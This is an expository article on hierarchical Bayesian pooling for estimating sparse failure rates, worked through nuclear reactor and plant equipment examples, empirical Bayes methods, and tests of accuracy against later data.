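# Hierarchical Bayesian pooling of sparse failure data across related systems

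## Estimating a failure rate from few failures

Hierarchical Bayesian pooling is a statistical method for estimating how often each of several similar systems fails when none has failed often enough to give a reliable figure by itself. An analyst treats the systems as a family, uses all their records to work out which failure rates are common in that family, and then adjusts the result for each system using its own record. Engineers who assess the risk of nuclear plants have used the method since about 1980, and much of the evidence from worked cases comes from them. More recently, researchers have begun to apply related models to AI systems, whose serious failures are also rare and whose records are short.

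Oconee 2, a nuclear reactor in South Carolina, was critical (its chain reaction was sustaining itself) for all 8,784 hours of 1984 and had no unplanned shutdowns. The obvious estimate of its shutdown rate, the number of shutdowns divided by the number of hours, is therefore zero. Nobody who works with reactors believes that figure, since it would mean that no pump failure, false alarm or grid disturbance could ever shut Oconee 2 down. In a risk study, analysts multiply the frequency of an initiating event, such as a shutdown, by the probabilities that the safety systems then fail, so a shutdown rate of zero gives every accident that begins with a shutdown a calculated frequency of zero.

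### Rates, exposure and counts

A system's failure rate, usually written λ, is the number of failures to expect per unit of operating time. Exposure is the operating time, or the number of demands or runs, over which the analyst counts failures. If failures arrive independently of one another and at a constant rate, the count *x* over an exposure *t* follows the Poisson distribution:

P(*x* failures in time *t*) = e^(−λt) (λt)^x / x!

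Some equipment sits idle until it is needed. An emergency diesel generator, for example, either starts when the grid fails or does not. Hours spent idle are a poor measure of how often such equipment has been tested, so the analyst counts demands instead and estimates a probability *p* of failure on each. The number of failures in *n* demands then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin.

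The raw estimate is failures divided by exposure, which is *x*/*t* for a rate and *x*/*n* for a probability. It is the value that makes the observed count most probable, and it works well with hundreds of failures. With few failures, its weakness is that it doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, list 23 records of lost offsite power, when a nuclear plant loses its supply from the grid. One record has a single event in 3.9 years and another has three events in 11.8 years. Both give a raw estimate of about 0.25 a year, although the longer record is better evidence. Two other records, one covering 10 years and one covering 26, have no events, so both give an estimate of zero.

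The relative uncertainty of a raw estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the failure count. A hundred failures determine a rate to within about 10 per cent, four failures to within about 50 per cent, and one failure hardly at all. The formula breaks down when the count is zero. If there are no failures over exposure *t*, we can conclude at 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*t*, which for Oconee 2 means fewer than about three unplanned shutdowns per year of continuous running.

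### Prior, posterior and the gamma update

Bayesian statistics combines a short failure record with what the analyst knew before seeing the system's own data. The prior expresses that earlier knowledge as a probability distribution over the possible values of λ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed count at each value of λ, then rescales the product to give the posterior, which is the distribution over λ given both the earlier knowledge and the data. A 90 per cent credible interval is a range that holds 90 per cent of the posterior probability. If the prior and the Poisson model are right, the rate lies in that range with probability 0.9, an interpretation that a classical confidence interval does not allow.

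For Poisson counts the arithmetic becomes very simple if the prior is a gamma distribution. A gamma(*a*, *b*) distribution covers the positive numbers, has mean *a*/*b*, and has a density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). The Poisson probability of *x* failures in time *t* is proportional to λ^x e^(−λt). Multiplying the two adds the exponents:

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × λ^x e^(−λt) = λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+t)λ)

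After *x* failures in exposure *t*, a gamma(*a*, *b*) prior on the failure rate becomes a gamma(*a* + *x*, *b* + *t*) posterior, with mean (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *t*). The prior is called conjugate because the posterior stays in the same family. It has the same effect as an imaginary earlier record of *a* failures in exposure *b*. Similarly, for binomial data, a beta(*a*, *b*) prior on the probability of failure becomes beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*) after *x* failures in *n* demands.

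The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for adding as little information as possible, is gamma(0.5, 0), equivalent to half a failure in zero hours. Applied to Oconee 2, it gives a posterior of gamma(0.5, 8,784 hours). The mean is half a shutdown per year of continuous running, and the 90 per cent credible interval runs from 0.002 to 1.9 shutdowns per year. The estimate is no longer zero, but the upper end of the interval is nearly a thousand times the lower end.

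Kelly and Atwood obtained a more informative prior for lost offsite power, gamma(2.1, 23 years), which has a mean of 0.09 events a year and 90 per cent of its probability between 0.02 and 0.2. Updating it with the record of no events in 26.3 years gives gamma(2.1, 49.3 years). The mean falls to 0.043 a year, or about one event every 23 years. The 90 per cent interval runs from 0.008 to 0.10, a factor of twelve, which is a range an engineer could use.

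When a system has had no failures, the numerator of the posterior mean comes entirely from the prior. Doubling *a* doubles the estimate, however long the system has run without failing. The analyst therefore needs a good reason for the choice of prior, and the records of similar systems are the most natural source of one.

### Three ways to treat many similar systems

A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook for risk analysts lists Oconee 2 among 66 reactors, which together had 361 unplanned shutdowns in 1984, an average of 5.5 per reactor. An analyst who wants a rate for each reactor can analyse each reactor's data alone, pool the data completely, or pool them partially.

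Analysing each reactor alone allows for real differences between them, but it also treats chance variation as real difference. Suppose that all 66 had the same rate, 5.5 shutdowns a year, and ran for the same length of time. Their counts would still vary by chance, and about nine reactors in ten would record between two and nine shutdowns. Anyone who took the raw estimates at face value would wrongly conclude that some reactors were more than four times as prone to shut down as others.

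The records of lost offsite power show the same effect in real data. Eight of the 23 have no events, while the other raw estimates run from 0.07 to 0.28 a year. Together the records hold 29 events in 332 years, a common rate of 0.087 a year. If every site had that rate, about seven of the 23 would still be expected to have no events, so the eight without any may not be unusually secure. Kelly and Atwood also computed a separate 95 per cent interval for each record, found that most of the intervals overlap, and inferred that the sites do not differ much.

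Complete pooling assumes that all the systems share one rate and combines their data. With 361 shutdowns, the 90 per cent interval for the 1984 reactors extends only about 9 per cent either side of the estimate. This interval measures uncertainty about the fleet's average rate, not how far any one reactor lies from that average, and it narrows with each reactor added, whether or not that reactor resembles Oconee 2.

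Oconee 2's record fits poorly with the pooled rate. No reactor could log more than 8,784 critical hours that year, so the pooled rate must have been at least 5.5 shutdowns per year of continuous running. At that rate, a reactor has about a 1 in 240 chance of running for 8,784 hours without a shutdown. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because Oconee 2 was singled out as the quietest of 66 reactors, and the chance that at least one of them would manage such a run is as high as one in four. One year without a shutdown cannot prove that Oconee 2 is better than average, but it is a poor reason to assign the reactor a rate of 5.5 and claim to know it within 9 per cent.

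Other data provide overwhelming evidence against a common rate. Kelly and Atwood re-examine failure records for digital instrumentation and control equipment in which many of the separate intervals do not overlap. One pooled rate would be far too high for some items and far too low for others, and its narrow interval would not reflect these errors.

Partial pooling estimates each system's failure rate from its own data and, to a degree the model determines, from the other systems' data. The analyst assumes that the true rates differ but come from one population distribution. The pooled records help to estimate this distribution, which serves as the prior for each system's rate. Assuming a common distribution rests on a judgement called exchangeability, which means that nothing known in advance distinguishes the systems' rates.

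The idea comes partly from statistics, where Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that pulling three or more separate estimates towards a common value can lower their total error. It also comes from risk studies of individual nuclear plants from around 1980, and from the "two-stage" procedure that Kaplan described in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data* (1983). That procedure uses Bayes' theorem first to derive a generic distribution of rates and then to adapt it to one machine.

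Later versions depended on the computing power available. Kelly and Atwood call Kaplan's procedure "a first cousin" of modern hierarchical analysis. They explain that the exact calculation requires an integral that was hard to evaluate at the time. Kaplan replaced it with a sum over a grid of discrete values. Much of the work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead used empirical Bayes, which finds the single population distribution that best fits the pooled data and uses it as the prior for each system. Free simulation software later made full hierarchical Bayes practical. This method places a further prior, the hyperprior, on the population distribution and carries the uncertainty about that distribution through to every estimate.

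The gamma(2.1, 23 years) prior for lost offsite power is an empirical Bayes result, fitted to all 23 records at once. Applying the update rule to five of those records shows how the three treatments differ (all rates are events per year):

| Record | Alone (raw estimate) | Complete pooling | Partial pooling (posterior mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 events in 26.3 years | 0 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| 0 events in 10.1 years | 0 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
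| 1 event in 3.9 years | 0.25 | 0.087 | 0.12 |
| 3 events in 11.8 years | 0.25 | 0.087 | 0.15 |
| 5 events in 21.5 years | 0.23 | 0.087 | 0.16 |

Partial pooling can give different estimates to sites whose raw estimates are the same or nearly the same. Twenty-six years without an event lower the estimate more than ten do. Three events in 11.8 years raise it more than one event in 3.9 years, because the longer record carries more weight against the prior. Partial pooling also changes the order of the sites. The site with five events has a lower raw estimate than the two above it in the table, but the highest estimate after partial pooling, because its record is long enough to make bad luck a less likely explanation.

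These figures depend on a prior estimated from the same 23 records it then corrects, and the fit treats the prior's parameters, 2.1 and 23, as known exactly. Kelly and Atwood tested the effect of this by running the full hierarchical version on the same data. The population distribution again had a mean of 0.09 a year and a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.20. They warn that the two methods will not always agree so closely, and that the full version tends to give wider intervals because it allows for error in the fitted population.

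## How a two-level model shares data between systems

The gamma(2.1, 23 years) prior that Kelly and Atwood fitted to records of lost offsite power comes from a two-level model. The upper level describes how failure rates vary from site to site, and the lower level describes how many failures a site with a given rate will record. The model determines how much each site's estimate draws on data from the other sites.

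### From a population to a count

The model is easiest to follow in the order in which it would generate data. First comes the population distribution of failure rates, here a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. Each plant's true rate is one random draw from it:

λᵢ ~ gamma(α, β)

The sign ~ means "has the distribution", and the subscript *i* labels the plant. Each plant then runs for its exposure *t*ᵢ and records a Poisson number of failures:

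*x*ᵢ ~ Poisson(λᵢ*t*ᵢ)

An analyst sees only the counts and the exposures, and has to reason back from them to the rates and to α and β. To do so, the analyst first removes the unknown rate, by averaging the Poisson probability of *x* failures over every rate that the population allows. The result is the negative binomial distribution:

P(*x* failures in time *t*) = Γ(α + *x*) / (Γ(α) *x*!) × (β/(β + *t*))^α × (*t*/(β + *t*))^x

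Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Everything in the formula except α and β is known, so the analyst can multiply the probabilities for all the plants and search for the empirical Bayes estimates, which are the values of α and β that make the product largest.

Counts can reveal the spread of the true rates because the negative binomial varies more than the Poisson. Both have the same mean, α*t*/β, but the variance of the negative binomial is 1 + *t*/β times as large. If the counts scatter only as much as Poisson variation would produce, the best-fitting population is narrow, and any extra scatter widens it.

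Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, note that nuclear analysts also call this model the "plant variability model" or "source-to-source variability model", among other names. They report that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to summarise industry experience, typically since 1998, as gamma distributions for rates and beta distributions for failures on demand. The Commission then uses these distributions in its risk models of US commercial plants.

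### The estimate as a weighted average

Once α and β have values, the rest is the gamma update, which gives a posterior mean of (α + *x*)/(β + *t*). Splitting this fraction in two, then multiplying and dividing the first part by β and the second by *t*, gives

(α + *x*)/(β + *t*) = [β/(β + *t*)] × (α/β) + [*t*/(β + *t*)] × (*x*/*t*)

Here α/β is the population mean and *x*/*t* is the plant's raw estimate. The two weights add to one, so the posterior mean always lies between the population mean and the raw estimate. Shrinkage is the pull towards the population mean, and its strength is the weight β/(β + *t*). If a plant's exposure equals β, its posterior mean is halfway between the population mean and the raw estimate. At nine times that exposure, the population mean has a weight of one tenth.

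The value of β depends on the spread. A gamma distribution has mean μ = α/β and variance σ² = α/β², so β = μ/σ², and the weight on the population mean becomes

β/(β + *t*) = (μ/*t*) / (μ/*t* + σ²)

μ/*t* is the variance that chance alone produces in a typical plant's raw estimate, and σ² is the variance of the true rates. The weight on the population mean is therefore the fraction of the total variance that is due to chance. If the true rates don't differ, σ² is zero, the weight is one, and the model reduces to complete pooling. As σ² grows, the weight falls towards zero and each plant's estimate approaches its raw estimate.

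The same weights can also be expressed in failures. Since μβ = α, a plant's own record gets the weight μ*t*/(α + μ*t*), where μ*t* is the number of failures expected at a typical plant over that exposure. The population counts for as much as α failures. For lost offsite power α is 2.1, so a site's own record outweighs the pool only after 23 years, when a typical plant would be expected to have had about two losses. For a much rarer kind of failure with the same relative spread, this would take far longer than the life of any plant.

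### The 66 reactors of 1984

Example 8.1 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook applies this model to the unplanned reactor shutdowns of 1984. The fitted population distribution for the 66 reactors is gamma(1.39, 1.211), with exposure in thousands of critical hours. Its mean is 1.15 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, and 90 per cent of its probability lies between about 0.12 and 3.1, a 26-fold range in true rates. The second parameter, β, is 1,211 hours, about seven weeks of continuous running.

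Two reactors at opposite ends of the list show the effect (rates are shutdowns per 1,000 critical hours):

| Reactor | Record | Raw estimate | Weight on population mean | Posterior mean | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callaway | 12 in about 1,500 hours | 7.98 | 0.45 | 4.93 | 2.9 to 7.3 |
| Oconee 2 | 0 in 8,784 hours | 0 | 0.12 | 0.139 | 0.014 to 0.37 |

Callaway had only just opened and had run for slightly longer than β, so the population mean and its own record get nearly equal weight: 0.45 × 1.15 + 0.55 × 7.98 = 4.93. Its estimate drops by more than a third, and the credible interval lies entirely below the raw estimate. Oconee 2 ran for more than seven times β, so its own record has a weight of 0.88. Its raw estimate is zero, however, so its posterior mean comes entirely from the population: 0.12 × 1.15 = 0.139.

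Oconee 2's pooled estimate is 1.2 shutdowns per year of continuous running, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.13 to 3.3. The Jeffreys prior gave 0.5 a year, with an interval from 0.002 to 1.9. Pooling more than doubles the estimate and reduces the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end from nearly 1,000 to 26. Almost all of the narrowing comes at the lower end, because the other reactors' records make a rate of one shutdown in several centuries very unlikely.

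The whole posterior matters for prediction, not only its mean. With the rate fixed at 1.2 a year, the chance that Oconee 2 gets through another full year without a shutdown is e^(−1.2), about 30 per cent. Averaging over the posterior gives

((β + *t*)/(β + *t* + *T*))^(α + x)

for a future exposure *T*, which comes to about 42 per cent for a year. The true rate may well be lower than the mean, and each low rate that remains possible makes a clean year more likely.

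Two other reactors, Diablo Canyon 1 and Salem 1, swap rank when ordered by posterior mean instead of raw estimate, because their exposures differ. If two reactors had run for the same time, the same weights would apply to both, and the one with more shutdowns would stay ahead. When exposures differ, the estimate based on less running time moves a larger fraction of the way towards 1.15. A swap happens when the reactor with the more extreme raw estimate also has the shorter record, and so moves past the other. For example, a reactor that ran all year and had 48 shutdowns would have a raw estimate of 5.5, well below Callaway's 7.98, but its posterior mean of 4.94 would put it just ahead of Callaway.

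### Failures on demand

For equipment that fails on demand, the population distribution is a beta and the counts are binomial:

*p*ᵢ ~ beta(α, β)

*x*ᵢ ~ binomial(*n*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ)

The population mean is α/(α + β). The posterior mean again splits into a weighted average:

(α + *x*)/(α + β + *n*) = [(α + β)/(α + β + *n*)] × α/(α + β) + [*n*/(α + β + *n*)] × (*x*/*n*)

The sum α + β sets the population's weight in each estimate, as β did for rates, and is measured in demands. Suppose that the failure probabilities of emergency diesel generators at many plants follow a beta(1, 99) distribution, with a mean of one failure in 100 starts. The population then has the same weight as 100 test starts. A generator with no failures in 50 starts gets an estimate of 1/150, or 0.7 per cent. One with two failures in 50 gets 3/150, or 2 per cent, which is half its raw estimate of 4 per cent.

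An analyst fits α and β by averaging the binomial over the beta population, as before, and maximising the product of the resulting beta-binomial probabilities. When failures are rare, the beta-binomial and gamma-Poisson models give nearly the same answers, because a binomial count with many demands and a small failure probability is almost exactly Poisson.

### One fitted population or many possible ones

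A common objection to empirical Bayes is that it counts the data twice, which is likely to make the results overconfident. For example, the analyst uses Oconee 2's year without a shutdown to help set α and β, then uses it again to update the prior for Oconee 2.

The reply begins with full hierarchical Bayes, which puts a hyperprior on α and β. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior for one system's rate as

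p(λᵢ | all data) ∝ P(*x*ᵢ | λᵢ) × ∫ p(λᵢ | α, β) p(α, β | the other systems' data) dα dβ

The integral is a prior for λᵢ built entirely from the hyperprior and the other systems, and the system's own count enters exactly once, in P(*x*ᵢ | λᵢ). The same posterior has a second form, which Kelly and Atwood use:

p(λᵢ | all data) = ∫ p(λᵢ | *x*ᵢ, α, β) p(α, β | all data) dα dβ

This is an average of gamma(α + *x*ᵢ, β + *t*ᵢ) distributions, weighted by how plausible each pair of α and β is given all the records. The system's own count now appears in both factors, but it is not double counted, because the two forms are equal. The first factor gives the rate that the count implies for a given population, and the second includes the count's evidence about the population.

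Empirical Bayes keeps the second form but replaces the distribution over α and β with the single best-fitting pair. Its fault is that it ignores the uncertainty in that pair. This matters little in a pool of 66 reactors, because no single reactor has much influence on the fit. In a pool of four or five, the fitted population may largely reflect the system whose estimate the analyst wants to correct, and the method makes no allowance for how different that population might have looked with other data.

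The size of the omission follows from a standard identity for variances:

Var(λᵢ) = average of Var(λᵢ | α, β) + variance of E(λᵢ | α, β)

Empirical Bayes reports only the first term. In 1989 the statisticians Robert Kass and Duane Steffey published an approximation to the second. It combines the sampling variances of the fitted parameters with the sensitivity of each system's estimate to them. For the gamma-Poisson model, raising α by one unit raises the posterior mean *m* by 1/(β + *t*), and raising β by a small amount lowers it at a rate of *m*/(β + *t*). The Kass-Steffey correction therefore adds

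(V_α − 2*m*C + *m*²V_β) / (β + *t*)²

to the posterior variance. V_α and V_β are the variances of the fitted α and β, C is their covariance, and an analyst can read all three from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak. A gamma distribution with the same mean and the larger variance then supplies a wider credible interval.

By a rough calculation, if the 66 true rates were known exactly, the correction would add about 3 per cent to Oconee 2's posterior variance and about 7 per cent to Callaway's. The true additions are somewhat larger, because the rates can only be estimated from the counts. The correction is inversely proportional to the number of systems, so for a similar pool of five reactors the figures would be about 35 and 90 per cent. The approximation relies on a large pool and is not trustworthy for one that small. Full hierarchical Bayes is then the better choice, although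 its hyperprior will have more influence on the answer than in a large pool.

Full hierarchical Bayes can be difficult to compute. The usual software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo simulation, which generates a long chain of values of α and β that, given enough time, appear in proportion to their posterior probability. Kelly and Atwood ran two such chains on the 23 records of lost offsite power. After 100,000 steps the chains had not settled on the same distribution, and after more than a million their estimates still differed significantly, so an analyst who relied on a single short chain might have reported a different result. The data determine the mean rate, α/β, much better than they determine either parameter, so α and β rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.98. This makes the simulation very slow to cover the range of likely values. Kelly and Atwood rewrote the model in terms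 of the mean and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean, which for a gamma distribution is 1/√α), and the chains then agreed within a couple of thousand steps.

Gelman (2016), in *Actually, I'd just do full Bayes*, regards the name "empirical Bayes" as misleading because all Bayesian inference is conditional on data, so estimating the population's parameters as single points adds nothing empirical. He says the name arose to contrast the method with a simpler kind of Bayesian analysis, in which analysts chose those parameters from prior knowledge alone. He accepts point estimates as a way to save computing time, and for very large models he suggests fixing the parameters at reasonable values and dropping the upper level altogether. Most failure-rate problems involve only a few dozen counts, so saving computing time is a weak reason to use point estimates.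 Better reasons are that empirical Bayes results are easy to check by hand and, in a large pool, usually differ little from those of the full calculation. Gribok and colleagues add that empirical Bayes approximates the full method when both assume the same family of population distributions, but can otherwise give significantly different results.

### How accurate the pooled estimates are

If the model is right and α and β are known, the expected squared error of each kind of estimate has a simple formula. For a system with exposure *t*, drawn at random from the population, the expected squared errors are:

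- μ/*t* for the raw estimate;
- σ² for the population mean;
- (μ/*t*) × *t*/(β + *t*) for the posterior mean, which also equals σ² × β/(β + *t*).

Partial pooling is therefore more accurate than both alternatives, and the weights give the size of the improvement. For a site with 14 years of data, the average in the records of lost offsite power, the partially pooled estimate would have 38 per cent of the raw estimate's squared error. For a reactor that ran for the whole of 1984, the figure would be 88 per cent, because the reactor's own record was already fairly informative. At Callaway's exposure, it is 55 per cent.

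Simulations that draw rates from a gamma distribution and counts from a Poisson distribution will reproduce these ratios, apart from a small loss from estimating α and β. They are useful for checking software and seeing how the method behaves in small pools. They can't show whether the rates at real plants come from a single gamma distribution, because they assume it.

The formulas also describe an average over the population, and an individual system can do worse. For a system whose true rate is λ, the expected squared error of the posterior mean is

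(*t*/(β + *t*))² × λ/*t* + (β/(β + *t*))² × (λ − μ)²

The first term is the error due to chance, which shrinkage reduces. The second is a bias towards the population mean, which the raw estimate doesn't have. Comparing the sum with the raw estimate's λ/*t* shows that partial pooling is the worse choice whenever

(λ − μ)² > λ(1/*t* + 2/β)

For a reactor with Callaway's exposure, pooling typically makes the estimate less accurate if the true rate is above about 4.3 shutdowns per 1,000 hours or below about 0.3. The fitted population places about one reactor in 80 above that range and about one in six below it. The harm to the reliable reactors is small in absolute terms, since their estimates come out only a little too high. The harm to the unreliable ones is larger and more dangerous, because their estimates are usually too low. If Callaway's true rate were 8, its raw estimate would typically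 be wrong by 2.3 and its pooled estimate by 3.3. The fitted gamma distribution gives a rate that high a chance of only about one in 6,000, so whether to worry depends on how far the analyst trusts the tail of that distribution.

#### A test against later data

Gribok and colleagues at the Idaho National Laboratory tested these methods on plant records from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor operating experience database. The records covered five types of component that can fail while running: accumulators, air handling units, chillers, motor-driven compressors and motor-driven pumps. They used nine methods to estimate each plant's failure rate from the 1998 to 2000 data alone, then compared the estimates with the raw rates for 2001 to 2015. They treated the later rates as the truth because that period was five times as long. They scored each method by its root mean square error across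 plants.

The nine methods included the raw estimate, the industry average (complete pooling), two priors meant to add little information, and several forms of empirical Bayes. One of these forms was the James-Stein estimator, which grew out of Stein's result. Another, which the researchers preferred, was a nonparametric version that doesn't assume a gamma distribution. It uses the observed counts to estimate a smooth population distribution that could have produced them.

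That nonparametric method, the James-Stein estimator and the industry average had the lowest errors, in some cases about half that of the raw estimate. The other empirical Bayes methods, including the fitted gamma population, formed a middle group with the raw estimate, and the two low-information priors had the highest errors. These results support the standard gamma-Poisson method less than the overall conclusion that empirical Bayes outperforms raw estimates might suggest. Gribok had also helped develop the best-performing nonparametric method, which has two settings that the analyst must choose, according to the Gribok and colleagues conference slides.

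The slides also give some of the pump data, and these help to explain the ranking. Across the industry there were 55 failures in 9.3 million run hours in the first period and 168 in 50.3 million in the second. The slides print records for five plants, the first three and the last two in the list. Dividing failures by hours gives the following rates per million run hours:

| Plant | Raw estimate, 1998–2000 | Industry average, 1998–2000 | Recorded rate, 2001–2015 |
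|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 36.4 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Plant 2 | 0 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Plant 3 | 0 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Plant 94 | 29.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Plant 95 | 21.5 | 5.9 | 4.9 |

Plants 1, 94 and 95 looked four to six times worse than average in the first period and were close to average afterwards. Most of their bad record was probably chance, and shrinkage would have removed much of the error. Plant 2 had no failures in its first 26,280 hours and was slightly worse than average after that.

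The success of the industry average surprised the researchers, since a statistical test had clearly rejected the idea that all plants share one rate. The two findings are compatible because, with 99 plants, such a test can detect differences too small to estimate plant by plant. The average plant had only 0.56 pump failures in the first period. Even if the true rates varied so widely that their standard deviation equalled their mean (α = 1), a typical plant's own record would deserve a weight of only 0.56/1.56, or about 36 per cent. With so little data per plant, an estimate that ignores the plant's own record loses little accuracy.

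The same scarcity explains why the low-information priors perform poorly. The Jeffreys prior adds half a failure to every plant's record. Over 99 plants, that adds almost 50 imaginary failures to the 55 real ones, so the estimates are nearly twice as high on average. For Plant 2, it gives 19 failures per million hours, which is further from the later rate of 7.6 than the raw estimate of zero was.

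The improvement was also uneven. Gribok and colleagues found that their best method did worse than the raw estimate in about a third of cases: 33 of 99 plants for motor-driven pumps, 14 of 34 for air handling units, 13 of 34 for accumulators, 12 of 29 for compressors and 3 of 22 for chillers. They warn that the loss of accuracy can be particularly severe for a plant whose true failure rate is unusually high, as the bias term in the formula predicts. Analysts cannot know in advance which plants' estimates will get worse. Gribok and colleagues recommend empirical or hierarchical Bayes for accuracy across the industry, but advise looking at all the available methods for accuracy at one particular plant.

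Some of those losses may be less serious than the counts suggest. Plant 3 had no pump failures in either period, so its raw estimate of zero was scored as exactly right and any positive estimate as wrong, even though its pumps can't have a true failure rate of zero. One slide from Gribok and colleagues gives the number of plants where the raw estimate was better as 38, rather than the 33 in the table, and adds that only 13 of them had nonzero rates. If those are rates from the later period, as they seem to be, then in most of the cases where pooling lost, the rate treated as true was zero.

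The later rates are also a rough standard for other reasons. The average plant had fewer than two pump failures between 2001 and 2015, and even if all 99 plants had the same rate and running time, about 18 would have recorded none. The industry's pump failure rate also fell by more than 40 per cent between the two periods. Part of each method's error therefore comes from this change, which pooling across plants within the first period could not have corrected. The fall also favoured any method that happened to give low estimates.

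Gribok and colleagues scored only the point estimates and left the credible intervals for later work. For a system with no failures, a safety decision often depends on the upper end of the interval. Even if the average across a fleet is accurate, 90 per cent intervals may not contain the true rate nine times in ten, especially for the plants with the highest rates.

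## Assumptions about how much systems differ

The spread of the true failure rates across systems determines how much each system's estimate borrows from the pool, and it is the hardest quantity to estimate from sparse data. Every failure in any system helps estimate the average rate, but only variation between systems beyond what chance would produce is evidence that their true rates differ.

The 23 records of lost offsite power give only weak evidence that the sites differ. The fitted population, gamma(2.1, 23 years), makes the observed counts only 3.6 times as probable as a single common rate of 0.087 a year does. That ratio is too small to rule out identical sites, but the estimates depend heavily on which assumption is used. For a site with 14 years of data, the site's own record should get a weight of 38 per cent if the fitted population is right, and no weight if the sites are identical.

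### Six failures at 68 plants

Example 8.2 in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook has even sparser data. Standby equipment at 68 plants failed six times in 1,993 demands, or about 0.3 per cent. The best-fitting beta distribution, beta(0.137, 36.34), has a mean of 0.38 per cent and a very wide spread.

This example assumes, for simplicity, that all 68 plants faced the same number of demands. If they shared one failure probability, six failures would occur at six different plants about 80 per cent of the time. If their failure probabilities varied as widely as the fitted spread, that would happen only about 20 per cent of the time. The chance of two failures at one plant and the other four at separate plants would be about 19 per cent if the plants were identical and about 40 per cent with the wide spread. Moving one failure from one plant to another therefore changes the evidence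 from about four to one in favour of identical plants to about two to one in favour of very different ones.

The fitted spread has a large effect on each plant's estimate. The population distribution has the same weight as 0.137 failures in 36.5 demands, and the average plant had 29 demands. A plant with no failures in 29 demands gets an estimated failure probability of 0.2 per cent, while a plant with one failure in 29 gets 1.7 per cent, more than eight times as much. Complete pooling would give both 0.3 per cent.

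The credible intervals extend absurdly low. For the plant with no failures, the 5th percentile of the posterior is about 3 in a trillion. Equipment that reliable, started once a second, would fail about once in 10,000 years. Data from 29 demands cannot support such a figure, which comes from the shape of the beta distribution. When its mean is small, the distribution can represent a few bad plants only by giving most of the others failure probabilities close to zero. Its density near zero is proportional to *p*^(α−1), so when α is below one, the density rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. With α at 0.137, half of the population has a failure probability below 1 in 9,000.

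Later in the same chapter, the handbook criticises the gamma and beta distributions on these grounds and re-analyses the data with a logistic-normal population, in which the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), follows a normal distribution. The density then falls to zero as *p* does, and the lower bounds rise to believable values. As a rough guide to their size, a lognormal population (one in which the logarithm of the failure probability is normal) with the same mean and a hundredfold range between its 5th and 95th percentiles has a 5th percentile of about 1 in 7,000.

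The change of shape cures the lower tail but can make the mean unstable. Kelly and Atwood demonstrated this on the failure records for digital control equipment, in which the items differ enormously. They compared a gamma population with two versions of a lognormal, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate:

| Population distribution | Median rate | Mean rate | 90% interval |
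|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.00000007 to 0.43 |
| Lognormal, σ between 1 and 3.5 | 0.007 | 0.29 | 0.00009 to 0.49 |
| Lognormal, σ between 0 and 5 | 0.007 | 1.1 | 0.00006 to 0.55 |

The medians and the upper ends of the intervals barely change, while the mean rises twelvefold. The mean of a lognormal is e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ is the mean of the logarithm, so raising σ from 2 to 3 multiplies the mean by twelve without changing the median. In the last row the mean is twice the 95th percentile. Kelly and Atwood attribute the lower mean in the second row to earlier analysts' limits on σ, which were chosen by looking at the data and cut off the upper tail of σ's distribution. They suggest the median may represent such a population better than the mean.

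That advice works for describing the typical item, but not for estimating the expected number of failures across a fleet. That number depends on the mean, which depends on the few worst items, and the data contain the least information about those items.

### When no system has failed

The difficulty becomes extreme when every record in the pool is clean. Let μ now stand for the population mean rate, so that β = α/μ, and let each of *k* systems have run for the same exposure *t*. Setting *x* = 0 in the negative binomial formula gives the probability that one system has no failures:

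P(0 failures in time *t*) = (β/(β + *t*))^α = (1 + μ*t*/α)^(−α)

The records are independent once the population is fixed, so the probability that all *k* are clean is

(1 + μ*t*/α)^(−αk)

The true rates have standard deviation μ/√α, so for a given μ, α determines how much the systems differ. When α is large, the systems are nearly identical, and as α approaches infinity the formula approaches e^(−kμt), the result for complete pooling. When α is small, a few systems have most of the failures. As α approaches zero, the probability of *k* clean records approaches one for any value of μ.

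The table applies the formula to ten systems. The second column assumes that the average system should have failed once by now (μ*t* = 1). The third gives the highest μ*t* at which there is at least a 5 per cent chance that none of the ten would have failed. The last gives the posterior mean failure rate for a system with no failures when μ*t* = 1, in failures per exposure *t*.

| α | Chance of ten clean records | Highest μ*t* not rejected | Estimate for a clean system |
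|---|---|---|---|
| Identical systems | 0.00005 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | about 100 billion | 0.01 |

Ten clean records practically rule out a mean of one failure per exposure if the systems are identical, but with α at 0.01, that mean would produce ten clean records more often than not. To see why, suppose one system in a hundred fails 100 times in the exposure *t* and the other 99 never fail. The mean is still one failure per system, but ten systems picked at random will all be free of failures about 90 per cent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take a sample of about 300 systems.

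Running the same ten systems longer is a poor substitute for observing more systems, because it provides much information about those ten but little about an eleventh. At α = 0.01, doubling each system's exposure lowers the chance that every record is clean from 0.63 to 0.59, while doubling the number of systems lowers it to 0.40.

The last column shows that a wide spread has opposite effects on old and new systems. The posterior mean for a clean system is μα/(α + μ*t*), which cannot exceed α/*t*, so assuming a small α, and therefore a wide spread, gives every system with a clean record an optimistic estimate. A system with no record gets the full μ, which the clean records hardly constrain. The optimistic estimates also depend on the large probability that the gamma distribution puts near zero, which also produced the absurd lower bounds in Example 8.2.

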